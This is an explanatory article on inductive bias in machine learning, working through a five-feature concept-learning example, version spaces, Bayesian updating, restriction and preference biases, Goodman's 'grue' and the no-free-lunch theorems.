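# Inductive Bias: How Prior Assumptions Restrict What a Learner Considers

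## How a learner chooses among hypotheses

Inductive bias, a concept from machine learning and the study of human cognition, is whatever leads a learner to prefer one generalization over another when both fit the data it has seen. A learner is anything that infers a general rule from particular cases, such as a computer program, a child or a scientist. For example, if three measurements lie in a straight line on a graph, infinitely many curves also pass through them, so someone who chooses the straight line is relying on more than the measurements.

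This kind of choice is easiest to see in concept learning, where the learner works out what belongs to a category from labeled examples. One small case is enough to introduce most of the vocabulary.

### Instances, labels and hypotheses

*The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) describes objects as strings of digits, where each digit is 1 if the object has a particular feature and 0 if it doesn't. The first digit might record whether the object is red, and the second whether it is made of metal. With five features, 10000 stands for a red object that has none of the other four, and there are 2^5 = 32 possible objects.

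Each object is an *instance*. A concept sorts the instances into members and non-members, and the learner must find the true concept, called the *target concept*. A *label* is the correct answer for one instance, "member" or "non-member", and a *training example* is an instance together with its label. Servedio gives the everyday example of a child with a picture book. Each picture is an instance, and an adult supplies the label by telling the child whether the picture shows a dog.

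A *hypothesis* is one candidate rule that gives an answer for every possible instance, including those the learner has never seen. Each of the 32 objects can be a member or not, so there are 2^32 (4,294,967,296) hypotheses. Some are easy to state, such as "red objects are members", but most are arbitrary lists of objects with nothing in common. The *hypothesis space* is the set of hypotheses the learner can consider, which may be all 4.3 billion or far fewer. *Generalization* means giving correct answers for instances outside the training examples.

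One much smaller hypothesis space contains only conjunctions, which are rules that join their demands with "and". For each of the five features, a conjunction demands a 1, demands a 0, or makes no demand. With a question mark for "does not matter", 1???? is the hypothesis that an object is a member if its first feature is 1, and 1?0?? adds the demand that the third feature be 0. The hypothesis ????? accepts every object. Three options for each of five features make 3^5 = 243 conjunctions, roughly one in 18 million of the unrestricted hypotheses. "Red or metal" is not among them, and neither is "exactly two features present". (Some textbooks add a rule that accepts nothing, which would make 244. The first member the learner sees refutes that rule at once, so it makes no difference here.)

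### Elimination and the version space

The simplest way to use training examples is to list every hypothesis in the space and cross out each one that gets an example wrong. Tom Mitchell calls this procedure List-Then-Eliminate in his textbook chapter *Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering* (1997).

Suppose the learner starts with the 243 conjunctions and first sees 11111, a member. The learner discards every conjunction that contains a 0, because it would exclude this object. Each position in the remaining conjunctions holds either a 1 or a question mark, which leaves 2^5 = 32 conjunctions.

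The second example, 10000, is also a member. It rules out every conjunction that requires a 1 in any of the last four positions, so those positions must hold question marks. The first position can still hold either a 1 or a question mark, which leaves two conjunctions, 1???? and ?????.

The third example, 01111, is a non-member. The hypothesis ????? accepts every object, so it misclassifies this one. That leaves only 1????, the hypothesis that the first feature is 1.

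The same three examples narrow the unrestricted space much less. Each example fixes the answer for one object and leaves the others open, so it removes exactly half of the remaining hypotheses. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) states that with n possible inputs and k possible answers, k^(n−m) functions agree with any m observations. Here n is 32, k is 2 and m is 3, which leaves 2^29 hypotheses, including every possible labelling of the 29 objects the learner has not seen.

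| Latest training example | Conjunctions left | Unrestricted hypotheses left |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 243 | 4,294,967,296 |
| 11111, member | 32 | 2,147,483,648 |
| 10000, member | 2 | 1,073,741,824 |
| 01111, non-member | 1 | 536,870,912 |

The hypotheses in the space that agree with every example seen so far make up the *version space*. The term goes back to Mitchell (1977), in *Version Spaces*, who discussed the idea in connection with Meta-DENDRAL, a program that learned rules in chemical spectroscopy. For a hypothesis space H and a set of training examples D, where c(x) is the label of instance x, the definition is

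$$VS_{H,D} = \{\, h \in H : h(x) = c(x) \text{ for every example } (x, c(x)) \text{ in } D \,\}$$

The version space depends on H as well as D, as the last row of the table shows, but not on the order of the examples. If the non-member 01111 comes first, followed by 11111 and then 10000, the number of remaining conjunctions falls from 243 to 211, then 16, then 1, and the final hypothesis is the same.

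A learner can use a version space before it has shrunk to one hypothesis. After the first two examples, 1???? and ????? both classify every object beginning with 1 as a member. The learner has not seen fourteen of those sixteen objects, but it can label them as confidently as if only one hypothesis remained. The two hypotheses give different labels to all the objects that begin with 0. The main example in *Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering* is predicting on which days a man named Aldo enjoys his water sport, from six facts about the weather and the water. Four training days reduce 973 hypotheses to six. All six classify one new day as a day he enjoys the sport and another as a day he does not. They split three to three on a third day, and only two of the six classify a fourth as a day he enjoys it.

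If the learner may choose which object to ask about next, the best question is one that divides the version space evenly, because either answer then removes half of it. With perfect halving, the learner would find the target among 243 conjunctions in eight questions. But an even split is not always possible. In the five-feature world, every object satisfies exactly 32 of the 243 conjunctions, so no first question comes close to halving them. A learner can use version spaces both for such questions and for examples it receives passively. *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?* (2026) uses one version space for the positive examples and another for the answers to the learner's queries, and the hypotheses that remain possible are those in both.

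*SILICA* (Xu and Guan, 2026) tests language models using the same method of tracking which hypotheses remain. Eight yes-or-no features define 256 invented languages. A rule in the prompt leaves 128, and three dictionary entries reduce that number to 64, 32 and then 16. In one test item, "helu" means "fox" in all 16 remaining languages, but eight put the subject first and eight put the verb first. A model should therefore translate the word but decline to name the word order. Xu and Guan first tested small open models, of up to 32 billion parameters, without letting them write out their reasoning. Those that kept to the required format gave an answer about as often when the evidence left the question open as when it settled it. A model of 235 billion parameters that could reason in writing did better, but it got all eight questions right in only 11 of 192 groups.

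Listing every hypothesis soon becomes impractical as the space grows. Mitchell's candidate-elimination algorithm avoids the list by keeping only the most general and the most specific members of the version space, since every hypothesis between them also belongs to it. In the five-feature example, the general boundary after the first object is ????? and the specific boundary is 11111, which accepts only that object. The second object moves the specific boundary up to 1????. The third moves the general boundary down to 1???? as well, which ends the search.

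Other algorithms give up the version space and return a single hypothesis. Servedio describes one for conjunctions that begins with all ten possible demands, a 1 and a 0 for each feature, and strikes out every demand that some member violates. The object 11111 strikes out the five demands for a 0. The object 10000 then strikes out four of the demands for a 1, leaving 1????. The algorithm reaches this hypothesis after two examples, although ????? fits them equally well. It uses no non-members and always returns the narrowest conjunction that fits. Mitchell describes a closely related algorithm, Find-S, and notes that there is no clear reason to prefer the most specific hypothesis over the most general one. Because the preference does not come from the examples, it is an inductive bias.

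### Weighing hypotheses with Bayes' rule

Elimination relies on correct labels. Suppose the target concept is 1????, and 11111 and 01111 are labeled correctly, but 10000 is mistakenly labeled a non-member. Fifteen conjunctions fit all three examples, but the true one is not among them. If the learner next sees 11000, a member, only the false conjunction 11??? remains. The learner can detect a problem only when it sees that 10111 is also a member, which leaves the version space empty. David Poole and Alan Mackworth make the same point in *Learning as Refining the Hypothesis Space*, a section of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*: one misclassified example can make the whole system go wrong.

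A more forgiving method gives each hypothesis a probability and lets the data raise or lower it. The probabilities that the learner gives to the hypotheses before it sees the data are its *prior*. The *likelihood* of a hypothesis is the probability that the observed data would have come up if that hypothesis were true. Bayes' rule combines the two into a *posterior*, the probability of the hypothesis once the data are in. In words: multiply the prior of the hypothesis by its likelihood, then divide by the sum of the same product over all the hypotheses in the space. In symbols, for a hypothesis h and data d, with g standing for each hypothesis in the space H in turn,

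$$P(h \mid d) = \frac{P(h) \times P(d \mid h)}{\sum_{g \in H} P(g) \times P(d \mid g)}$$

The division makes the posteriors add up to 1, so a hypothesis can gain probability only if others lose it. Perfors (2012), in *Bayesian Models of Cognition*, calls this a "law of conservation of belief" and illustrates it with two bags of jellybeans. Bag A has one black bean, one red and two yellow. Bag B has two beans, both yellow. A friend who likes both bags equally picks one and draws a yellow bean, and the learner must infer which bag it came from.

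Each bag has a prior of 1/2. A yellow bean has probability 1/2 if the bag is A and probability 1 if it is B. The posterior of bag B is therefore

$$P(B \mid \text{yellow}) = \frac{\tfrac12 \times 1}{\tfrac12 \times 1 + \tfrac12 \times \tfrac12} = \frac23$$

The friend twice puts the bean back, mixes the beans and draws again from the same bag, and gets a yellow bean both times. Three yellow beans in a row have probability 1/8 if the bag is A and 1 if it is B. The posterior of bag B was 4/5 after the second draw and is 8/9 after the third. Elimination would have ruled out neither bag, because both can produce any number of yellow beans. Bayes' rule still gives bag B the higher posterior, because the run is certain under B and becomes less probable under A with each draw. A single red bean would have reduced the posterior of B to 0, because it has probability 0 under B.

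That last case shows how elimination can follow from Bayes' rule. Mitchell, in *Bayesian Learning*, another chapter of the 1997 textbook, assumes that the labels contain no errors, the target concept is in the hypothesis space, and every hypothesis has the same prior. Under these assumptions, the learner's belief is always spread evenly over the version space. Each of the 243 conjunctions has a prior of 1/243, and its likelihood is 1 if it agrees with all the labels and 0 otherwise. After the object 11111, the denominator of Bayes' rule is 32/243, because 32 conjunctions contribute 1/243 each and the others contribute nothing. Each of the 32 therefore has a posterior of 1/32, and the other 211 have 0. After the second example, the two remaining conjunctions have 1/2 each, and after the third, 1???? has probability 1.

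When labels can be wrong, the probabilities change more gradually. Suppose each label has a one in ten chance of being wrong, independently of the others. A conjunction's likelihood is then the product of 0.9 for each label it matches and 0.1 for each it misses. After the same three examples, 1???? has a likelihood of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729. Another 46 conjunctions miss one label and have a likelihood of 0.081 each, 180 miss two, and 16 miss all three. With equal priors, the posterior probability of 1???? rises from 0.4% to about 12%. It is nine times as probable as each of the 46 next most probable conjunctions, but together those 46 have about 61% of the probability. All 243 conjunctions still have a nonzero probability, so later examples can raise the probability of a hypothesis that a mislabeled example lowered.

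## What counts as an inductive bias

The learner in the five-feature example considered only conjunctions, and Find-S also preferred the most specific one that fit. Both the restriction and the preference are inductive biases under any of the usual definitions, but the definitions differ on what else the term covers.

### Competing definitions

The usual starting point is Tom Mitchell's 1980 definition of a bias as any basis for choosing one generalization over another, except strict consistency with the training examples. Paul Utgoff's 1986 definition does not exclude consistency. Buntine (1990), in *Myths and Legends in Learning Classification Rules*, quotes it as "the set of all factors that collectively influence hypothesis selection", given a set of training examples. Gordon and desJardins (1995), in *Evaluation and Selection of Biases in Machine Learning*, explicitly count consistency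 as a bias.

Requiring a concept to be consistent with every example hardly seems like an assumption when all the labels are correct, but it becomes one when labels are unreliable, because the learner then needs a rule for how much error to tolerate. In the earlier example of a mislabeled object, strict elimination threw out the true concept, whereas a learner that allowed one error would have kept it. The examples don't determine which rule is right. Mitchell's narrower definition is still useful for separating what the data contribute from what the learner adds.

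Gordon and desJardins divide biases into two types. A *representational bias* determines which hypotheses the learner can express, through the features it uses, the values they can take, and the language that combines them. A *procedural bias* determines how the learner moves among those hypotheses, and consists of the steps from one hypothesis to another and a ranking of the hypotheses. In Find-S, the restriction to conjunctions is representational. The procedural bias is to start with the most specific hypothesis and generalize only as far as each new member requires.

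The available steps matter because a learner may be able to express a hypothesis but never reach it. *Linking Rapid Learning to Compositional Structure in Neural Networks* (2026) develops this idea for networks that earlier training has prepared to learn new tasks quickly. It treats the states a network can readily reach from its starting state as part of the network's inductive bias. Which states are within reach depends partly on the data the network encounters, so this account makes Mitchell's distinction between the bias and the examples less clear.

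### Bias as a missing premise

Mitchell's 1997 textbook gives a more formal definition. A learner's answer about a new object doesn't follow logically from the training examples, so Mitchell asks what one would have to add to make it follow. Let L(x, D) be the label that learner L gives to a new instance x after training on the examples D. The learner's inductive bias is any minimal set of assumptions B such that, for every target concept, every set of examples of it and every new instance,

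$$B \wedge D \wedge x \vdash L(x, D)$$

The symbol ∧ means "and", and ⊢ means that the right-hand side can be proved from the left. "Minimal" excludes assumptions that the proof doesn't need.

One version of candidate elimination labels an object only when every hypothesis in the version space agrees on the label. Its inductive bias is the single assumption that the target concept is in the hypothesis space, which in this example is a set of conjunctions. If the only examples are the members 11111 and 10000, the target must be 1???? or ?????, the only conjunctions that accept both. Both hypotheses also accept 11000, so the assumption and the examples together prove that 11000 is a member. The hypotheses disagree about 01000, so the learner doesn't label it.

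Find-S labels 01000 a non-member. To justify that label, Mitchell adds a second assumption: every object is a non-member unless the learner's other knowledge entails the opposite. A learner that only memorizes its examples and gives no answer for other objects needs no assumptions. Mitchell ranks the three learners by the strength of their bias, from the memorizer (weakest) to Find-S (strongest). Learners with stronger biases label more unseen objects, and whether those labels are right depends on whether the assumptions are right.

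The definition is much harder to apply to a neural network. A network computes its output from its input using many adjustable numbers called *weights*. Training usually sets them by *gradient descent*, which repeatedly changes the weights a little in the direction that most reduces the error. In course notes on neural networks, Riddle (1998) attributes a network's bias to how gradient descent interacts with the set of functions the weights can represent. The result is roughly smooth interpolation. If two members have no non-members between them, the network will tend to label the points between them as members.

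A tendency of this kind doesn't entail any particular label. The network also produces an answer for every input, and if its weights start at random values, the same examples can produce different answers on different runs. A set B that entailed all of these answers would have to specify the starting weights and, in effect, the entire training program. It would meet the formal requirement but wouldn't describe what sort of function the network tends to learn.

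Researchers therefore describe a network's bias in other ways. Jin and Montúfar (2020) proved that training wide, shallow networks by gradient descent to predict numerical values favours functions close to certain smooth curves through the data points. The exact curves depend on how the network is initialized. They call this an *implicit bias* because it comes from the optimization procedure.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) proposes a way to measure bias from behaviour alone. The method applies a trained model to many small synthetic datasets and records how it extrapolates from each. If the model is biased toward Newtonian mechanics, for example, its predictions for two inputs should vary together across the datasets when the inputs represent similar physical states. The measure compares the model's pattern with the one an ideal Newtonian learner would produce.

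### Restriction and preference

A *restriction bias* excludes some hypotheses from the hypothesis space. A *preference bias* ranks or weights hypotheses without excluding any. Dietterich and Kong call these absolute and relative bias, respectively, in *Machine Learning Bias, Statistical Bias, and Statistical Variance of Decision Tree Algorithms*.

A restriction and a preference lead to different results when the target concept is one the learner did not expect, such as "exactly two features present". A learner restricted to the 243 conjunctions will never find this concept, however many examples it sees. Another learner considers all 4.3 billion hypotheses but chooses a conjunction whenever one fits. The members 11000, 00110 and 00011 leave it with only one conjunction, ?????, and the non-member 11111 rules that one out. The learner then considers other kinds of hypothesis, and with enough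 further examples it can reach the right one. In probabilistic terms, a restriction gives the hypotheses it excludes a prior of zero, while a preference gives the ones it disfavors a low prior that evidence can still raise.

Riddle (1999) contrasts candidate elimination with ID3, an algorithm that builds decision trees. Candidate elimination searches all of an incomplete hypothesis space, while ID3 searches only part of a complete one, working from simple hypotheses to complex ones. Riddle considers a preference bias, like ID3's, more desirable than a restriction bias, like candidate elimination's. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) calls restriction biases unnecessary and arguably undesirable. It recommends "soft inductive biases", which keep the hypothesis space large and favour some solutions within it.

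A common way to build in a preference is *regularization*, which adds a penalty for complexity to the learner's measure of error. If one hypothesis has an error of 3 and a penalty of 1, and another has an error of 2 and a penalty of 3, the learner chooses the first because its total is 4 and the other's is 5. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, classify one such rule as a preference bias because the rule chooses the model from the simpler class when two models fit equally well.

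The boundary between the two kinds isn't sharp. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that an optimization algorithm may reach only some of the functions in its model class, which effectively removes the others from that learner's space. *Restriction* and *preference* also don't correspond exactly to *representational* and *procedural*. Gordon and desJardins give beam width as an example of a procedural bias. A beam search keeps only a fixed number of promising candidates at each step, so a narrow beam can permanently lose a hypothesis that the language can express.

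The distinction between hard and soft constraints has become important in linguistics, where researchers argue about what children and language models need to learn a language. According to *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), the inductive biases of large networks depend less on hard limits on what the networks can represent than on soft constraints within those limits. Rawski and Heinz, two of the critics it replies to, doubt that the contrast between soft and hard constraints makes sense for learning at all.

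### Where the bias lies in four learners

**Linear regression** fits a straight line to data, or a flat surface if there are several inputs. Its main bias is a restriction to linear functions, which have the form h(x) = θ₀ + θ₁x for a single input. When no line passes through every point, it also needs a way to compare imperfect fits, and usually chooses the line with the smallest sum of squared errors. Another measure can give a different line, and the data alone do not determine which measure to use. For example, suppose three points have heights 0, 0 and 3, and the learner must choose a horizontal line. Minimizing squared errors puts the line at 1, the mean, while minimizing absolute errors puts it at 0, the median.

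**Nearest neighbour** gives a new object the label of the most similar stored example. It can draw a boundary of almost any shape, so it restricts very little. It assumes that similar objects have the same label, and most of its bias comes from how it measures similarity. For example, suppose a new fruit weighs 150 grams and is 10 centimetres long. One stored fruit weighs 152 grams and is 6 centimetres long, and another weighs 160 grams and is 10 centimetres long. If a difference of one gram counts the same as a difference of one centimetre, the first is nearer, at about 4.5 units against 10. If the lengths are in millimetres instead, the first is about 40 units away and the second, still 10 units away, becomes the nearest neighbour.

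**Decision trees** sort objects by a series of tests, usually on one feature at a time. As Poole and Mackworth note in *The Bias Involved in Version-Space Learning*, a tree can represent any Boolean function, that is, any rule with yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no answer. The bias is a preference for functions with small trees. Building a single tree from the top down adds another bias, because the first test affects every test below it, and the program may miss a smaller tree that begins differently. Buntine recommends describing what a learner should look for, given unlimited computing power, and separately describing how its algorithm departs from that ideal. Buntine found that many learning systems of the time had no specified ideal.

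**Convolutional networks**, which are common in image recognition, have strong restrictions in their wiring. If a layer turns a grey image of 32 by 32 pixels into another grid of the same size, and every output depends on every pixel, it has 1,024 × 1,024 = 1,048,576 weights. A convolutional layer can let each output depend only on a patch of three by three pixels, which leaves fewer than 10,000 weights. This assumes that nearby pixels belong together. The layer also uses the same nine weights at every position, which assumes that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. Shifting the image therefore shifts the output by the same amount, except at the edges, a property called translation *equivariance*. As *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* notes, a designer can also encourage this property without imposing it, for example by leaving all the weights free and penalizing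 departures from the shared pattern. A convolutional network also has the implicit bias of its training procedure.

### Other meanings of "bias"

*The Gold in Bias* (2026) uses the convolutional network to argue that an inductive bias is not necessarily harmful or a sign of error. The word "bias" suggests otherwise partly because it has other technical and everyday meanings.

In statistics, bias is the gap between the truth and a learner's average prediction over many possible datasets. Griffiths, in *Bayesian models as tools for exploring inductive biases*, points out that statistical bias depends on the true function, while inductive bias does not. A linear learner always returns a line, whatever the true function is. If the truth is y = 2x + 1, its statistical bias is zero. If the truth is y = x² and the learner has many points spread evenly between 0 and 1, it fits roughly y = x − 1/6,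 so at x = 0 it predicts about −1/6 instead of 0.

Dietterich and Kong observed the same dependence in C4.5, a decision-tree program. Its inductive bias was the same on each problem, but the number of systematic errors varied. For one problem, they trained it on 200 different datasets and tested the resulting trees on a grid of 22,801 points, counting an error as systematic if most of the trees made it. C4.5 made 297 systematic errors when the true boundary between two classes was a sloping line. It made only 177 when the boundary was at exactly 45 degrees, because the staircase shapes of the different trees tended to cancel out. It made none on a problem with only horizontal and vertical boundaries, which a tree can match exactly.

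Psychologists use *cognitive bias* for a systematic departure from ideally rational judgment, such as confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. *Shaping Shared Languages* (2025) separates such behavioural biases from the inductive biases that affect language learning, such as a preference for simple or compressible structure. An inductive bias is not in itself a lapse in reasoning, though the two kinds of bias can overlap, since a habit of thought that departs from ideal rationality may also determine how a person generalizes.

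In discussions of fairness, bias usually means that a system treats people in some groups worse than others. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (Waters and Honenberger, 2025) connects this meaning to inductive bias by defining bias as the violation of a symmetry standard that matters in the context. Under this definition, discrimination breaks a symmetry between people, and an inductive bias breaks one between hypotheses. An inductive bias can contribute to discrimination. If two groups follow different trends and a learner can fit only one line to everybody, the line will lie closer to the larger group's trend and make bigger errors for the smaller group.

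Finally, "bias" can also mean the constant that a unit in a neural network adds to its weighted inputs. In the linear function above, θ₀ plays this role. Removing it strengthens the inductive bias, because it shrinks the hypothesis space to lines through the origin.

### Hard cases

**Choosing the input features** happens before learning starts, but it affects which hypothesis the learner selects. In an example from Gordon and desJardins, a learner must predict which blocks will stay put on a table. Its training examples are a small blue cube that stays put and a small red sphere that rolls off. The learner may conclude that small blue blocks are stable if it favours size and colour, or that cubes are stable if it uses only shape. Both rules fit the examples, but only the second correctly predicts that a small blue sphere will roll off.

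Features can introduce a bias even when they preserve all the information. *Limitations*, a section from the third edition of Poole and Mackworth's textbook, replaces three yes-or-no features x, y and z with a, b and c. The new feature a is 1 when an odd number of x, y and z are 1, b is 1 when x and y differ, and c is 1 when y and z differ. The old features can be recovered from the new ones. But the rule "an odd number of x, y and z are 1" needs a large decision tree with the old features and only one test with the new ones. Each set of features also allows 27 conjunctions, of which only nine are the same in both: the one that accepts everything and the eight that each accept a single object. The recoding would not affect a learner that treats all possible labellings alike.

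**Data augmentation** adds altered copies of the training examples, such as mirror images of photographs, with the original labels. A learner that fits the enlarged dataset relies on an assumption, because nobody observed the labels of the copies. Assuming that a mirrored cat is still a cat is reasonable, but the same assumption would be wrong for the letter b, which turns into a d. In *informed machine learning*, the study of how to build prior knowledge into learners, the training data is one of four places where such knowledge can enter, along with the hypothesis set, the algorithm and the final choice of hypothesis, as *The FIL Hypothesis* (2026) recounts.

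How much an added example narrows the hypotheses depends on the hypothesis space. Suppose the learner in the five-feature world assumes that the fifth feature is irrelevant, so it copies the member 11111 as 11110 and labels the copy a member too. If the learner considers only conjunctions, the copy reduces the number remaining from 32 to 16, as many as if the learner had ruled out every conjunction that mentions the fifth feature. In the unrestricted space, the copy fixes the label of only one more object and leaves 2^30 hypotheses, whereas ruling out every hypothesis that depends on the fifth feature would have left 2^15.

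**Random tie-breaking** is harder to classify. If a learner flips a fair coin to choose between 1???? and ?????, a literal reading of Mitchell's 1980 definition includes the coin, because it is a basis for choosing other than the examples, yet the coin favours neither hypothesis. It makes more sense to regard the probabilities as the bias and the result of each flip as chance. Dietterich and Kong likewise count a network's random starting weights as a source of variance, the variation in what a learner produces from one run or dataset to another. Random choices can still favour some hypotheses. For example, drawing a network's weights at random favours functions that many settings of the weights produce.

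**Stopping training early** can make a learner return a hypothesis that fits the examples less well than another it could have reached. Suppose a model has one weight, the best fit to the data is 4, and each step of gradient descent covers half the remaining distance. Starting from 0, the weight moves to 2 and then 3. Starting from 10, it moves to 7 and then 5.5. Stopping after two steps therefore biases the learner toward hypotheses near its starting point. Practitioners often decide when to stop by checking the error on held-out examples, but they can then choose only among the hypotheses that training has passed through.

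The equivalent for decision trees is to stop growing the tree early or to prune it afterwards. Schaffer (1993), in *Overfitting Avoidance as Bias*, disputed that there are general statistical reasons to expect pruning to improve accuracy. A result from Dietterich and Kong supports that doubt. On a problem with six classes and no horizontal or vertical boundaries, pruning increased C4.5's average number of errors from 2,834 to 2,942.

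## Why a learner without assumptions cannot generalize

Features, pruning and stopping rules can all bring assumptions into learning, but a learner needs some assumptions to generalize. A short counting argument shows that a learner with no inductive bias has no basis for giving an unseen instance one label rather than another.

### Mitchell's futility argument

Mitchell's 1997 textbook describes a learner that tries to assume nothing. The argument needs three premises:

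1. Every set of instances is a candidate for the target concept.
2. The learner discards a hypothesis only if it disagrees with a training example.
3. The learner does not rank the hypotheses that remain.

For any instance x that is not among the training examples, each remaining hypothesis h has a counterpart h′ that gives x the opposite label and agrees with h everywhere else. The space contains h′ because it contains every set of instances, and the learner keeps h′ because it agrees with h on every training example. The remaining hypotheses therefore form pairs that disagree about x, so exactly half of them accept it. Without a ranking of the hypotheses, the learner has no basis for choosing a label for x.

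In the five-feature world, three examples leave this learner with 2^29 hypotheses. Half of them label the unseen object 11000 a member, and half label it a non-member. More examples do not settle the label of any object the learner has not seen. Even after 31 of the 32 objects, two hypotheses remain, and they label the last object differently. The learner restricted to conjunctions could label all 32 objects after three examples.

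The unbiased learner's most specific remaining hypothesis accepts only the members it has seen, and its most general one rejects only the non-members it has seen. Together they amount to a stored list of the examples, so the learner can classify instances it has seen but not new ones. Tolerating labelling errors makes no difference, because two hypotheses that differ only on an unseen instance make the same errors on the examples. To generalize, the learner has to exclude some hypotheses from its space (a restriction bias) or rank the hypotheses that remain (a preference bias).

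The same count works for any number of possible outputs. Ebtekar and colleagues show that when k outputs are possible, k^(n−m) functions fit observations of m of the n inputs, and k^(n−m−1) of them give each output at any unseen input. Any prediction is therefore right for one in k of these functions. A cleverer algorithm does no better, because it receives the same training data, and so makes the same prediction, whichever of these functions is the true one.

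The counting argument also applies to standard statistical methods. If a Bayesian learner starts with equal probabilities for all functions, its probability for each of the k possible outputs at an unseen input stays at 1/k, however much data it receives. A learner could also pick functions that fit the training data at random and test each on held-out data until one passes. That function matches the held-out data because the learner selected it for doing so, but its outputs on the remaining inputs are still random.

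### Three observations modulo 19

A learner needs some bias, and one way to provide it is to choose a small hypothesis space, which cannot fit every possible dataset. Ebtekar and colleagues test this idea with arithmetic modulo 19, which uses only the numbers 0 to 18 and returns to 0 after 18, so 18 + 3 = 2. The learner must identify a function f that maps each of these numbers to one of the same numbers. It observes that f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11, and must predict f(0).

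Most people would guess the function f₁(x) = x, which gives 0. But another function also fits:

$$f_2(x) = (x-4)(x-8)(x-11) + x \pmod{19}$$

The product is zero at 4, 8 and 11, so f₂ agrees with f₁ at all three observations. At 0, however, f₂ gives 9. Multiplying out the brackets turns f₂ into the cubic x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9. What the learner predicts depends on where it started:

| Hypothesis space | Functions in it | Functions that fit | Predictions for f(0) |
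|---|---|---|---|
| All functions | 19^19 | 19^16, about 288 quintillion | All 19 values, equally often |
| Polynomials of degree 3 or less | 130,321 | 19 | All 19 values, once each |
| a₁x + a₀ | 361 | 1 | 0 |
| x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀ | 361 | 1 | 9 |

The polynomials of degree 3 or less are a tiny fraction of all functions, yet restricting the learner to them doesn't narrow down f(0) at all. The ones that fit the data have the form x + c(x−4)(x−8)(x−11), and each of the 19 values of c gives a different value at 0. Each of the two spaces of 361 functions allows only one value of f(0), but that value differs between them.

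A learner that happened to start with the space containing f₂ would do well if the truth were f₂ and badly if it were f₁, and a learner that started with straight lines would do the reverse. Choosing the space that contains f₂ may still seem like cheating, as Ebtekar and colleagues concede, because its leading terms come from a formula built around the observations. But always preferring polynomials of low degree isn't safe either. The function that gives 0 for inputs up to 9 and 10 for the others is easy to describe, but that preference would be disastrous for learning it.

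### Hume and "grue"

The problem is older than machine learning. The website *No Free Lunch Theorems* traces it to David Hume, who wrote in 1739–40 that "we have no reason to draw any inference concerning any object" beyond those we have experienced. The fact that the sun has always risen does not logically imply that it will rise tomorrow. The past success of such predictions cannot justify them either, because relying on it already assumes that the future will resemble the past. *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) connects the mathematical results with the logical part of Hume's argument: for any learning algorithm, one can describe without contradiction a situation in which it fails.

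In the 1950s, the philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that even the assumption that the future will resemble the past does not determine what to predict. He called an object *grue* if somebody examines it before a fixed future date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. If all emeralds are green, one first examined after that date will be green, but if all emeralds are grue, it will be blue. Both predictions continue a pattern that has held without exception.

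Which colour words need a date in their definitions depends on which words a language treats as basic, so the date in the definition of "grue" is not enough to dismiss the word as artificial. If a language's basic colour words were "grue" and "bleen", where bleen things are blue if examined before the date and green otherwise, its speakers would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before the date, and bleen otherwise".

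The modulo-19 example has the same symmetry. We can record z = y − (x−4)(x−8)(x−11) instead of each output y. The three observations stay the same, because the product is zero at 4, 8 and 11, but f₂ is now z = x and f₁ is now a cubic. The space of functions x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀ becomes the space of straight lines. Whether a function is a straight line depends on the notation, just as whether emeralds keep their colour depends on the vocabulary.

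According to *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026), people choose the respects in which they expect the future to resemble the past before they use induction, and they cannot use induction to justify that choice. Goodman's answer was to prefer words that people have often used in earlier predictions. This matches actual practice, but it still relies on the past record.

### What the no-free-lunch theorems average over

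In *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, Wolpert (1996) proved that all learning algorithms have the same expected error on instances outside the training set, averaged over all possible target functions with equal weight. This and related results are called *no-free-lunch theorems*, because an algorithm that performs better than average on some problems must perform worse than average on others.

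Sterkenburg and Grünwald illustrate the idea with a person who gets oatmeal every morning and predicts whether it will be tasty (T) or not (N). Over three days there are eight possible histories. One learner predicts T on the first day and then predicts that each day will be like the day before. Another also starts with T but then always predicts the opposite of the day before.

| History | Errors if the learner expects repetition | Errors if it expects reversal |
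|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | 2 |
| TTN | 1 | 1 |
| TNT | 2 | 0 |
| TNN | 1 | 1 |
| NTT | 2 | 2 |
| NTN | 3 | 1 |
| NNT | 2 | 2 |
| NNN | 1 | 3 |

Each learner makes 12 errors in 24 predictions. Each makes no errors in one history, one error in each of three histories, two errors in each of three others, and is wrong every time in the last. The same is true of all 128 possible prediction rules for this problem, including the one that always predicts T.

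A formula shows where the equality comes from. For training data d, an algorithm's expected error on unseen instances is

$$E(\text{error} \mid d) = \sum_{h}\sum_{f} P(h \mid d)\, P(f \mid d)\, \text{err}(h, f)$$

Here P(h | d) is the probability that the algorithm chooses hypothesis h given the data d, P(f | d) is the probability that f is the true function given the same data, and err(h, f) is the share of unseen instances on which h and f differ. The algorithm affects only P(h | d), since P(f | d) depends only on the world. An algorithm does well when the two distributions match. If every function that fits the data is equally probable and there are two labels, then any h is wrong about half the unseen instances on average, so the algorithm's choice of h makes no difference.

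The theorem also covers methods for choosing between algorithms. In *cross-validation*, a researcher trains several algorithms on part of the data, tests them on the rest, and picks the one with the fewest errors. *Anti-cross-validation* picks the one with the most errors. Both procedures turn data into a hypothesis, so both count as learning algorithms, and they perform equally well under the uniform average. Wolpert (2020) remarks in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* that scientists dispute almost every preference in learning except the preference for testing on fresh data.

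The uniform average is the most controversial part of the theorem. Sterkenburg and Grünwald follow earlier critics in arguing that it amounts to assuming a random universe, in which the labels already seen carry no information about the others. No algorithm can learn in such a universe, so all of them perform equally on average. Wolpert replies that the uniform distribution is a tool for proving results about other distributions, and that using it does not require believing in it. Knowing that the real world is not uniform also does not show which algorithm suits it. The algorithms still perform equally when the average is taken over all possible distributions of problems instead of all problems.

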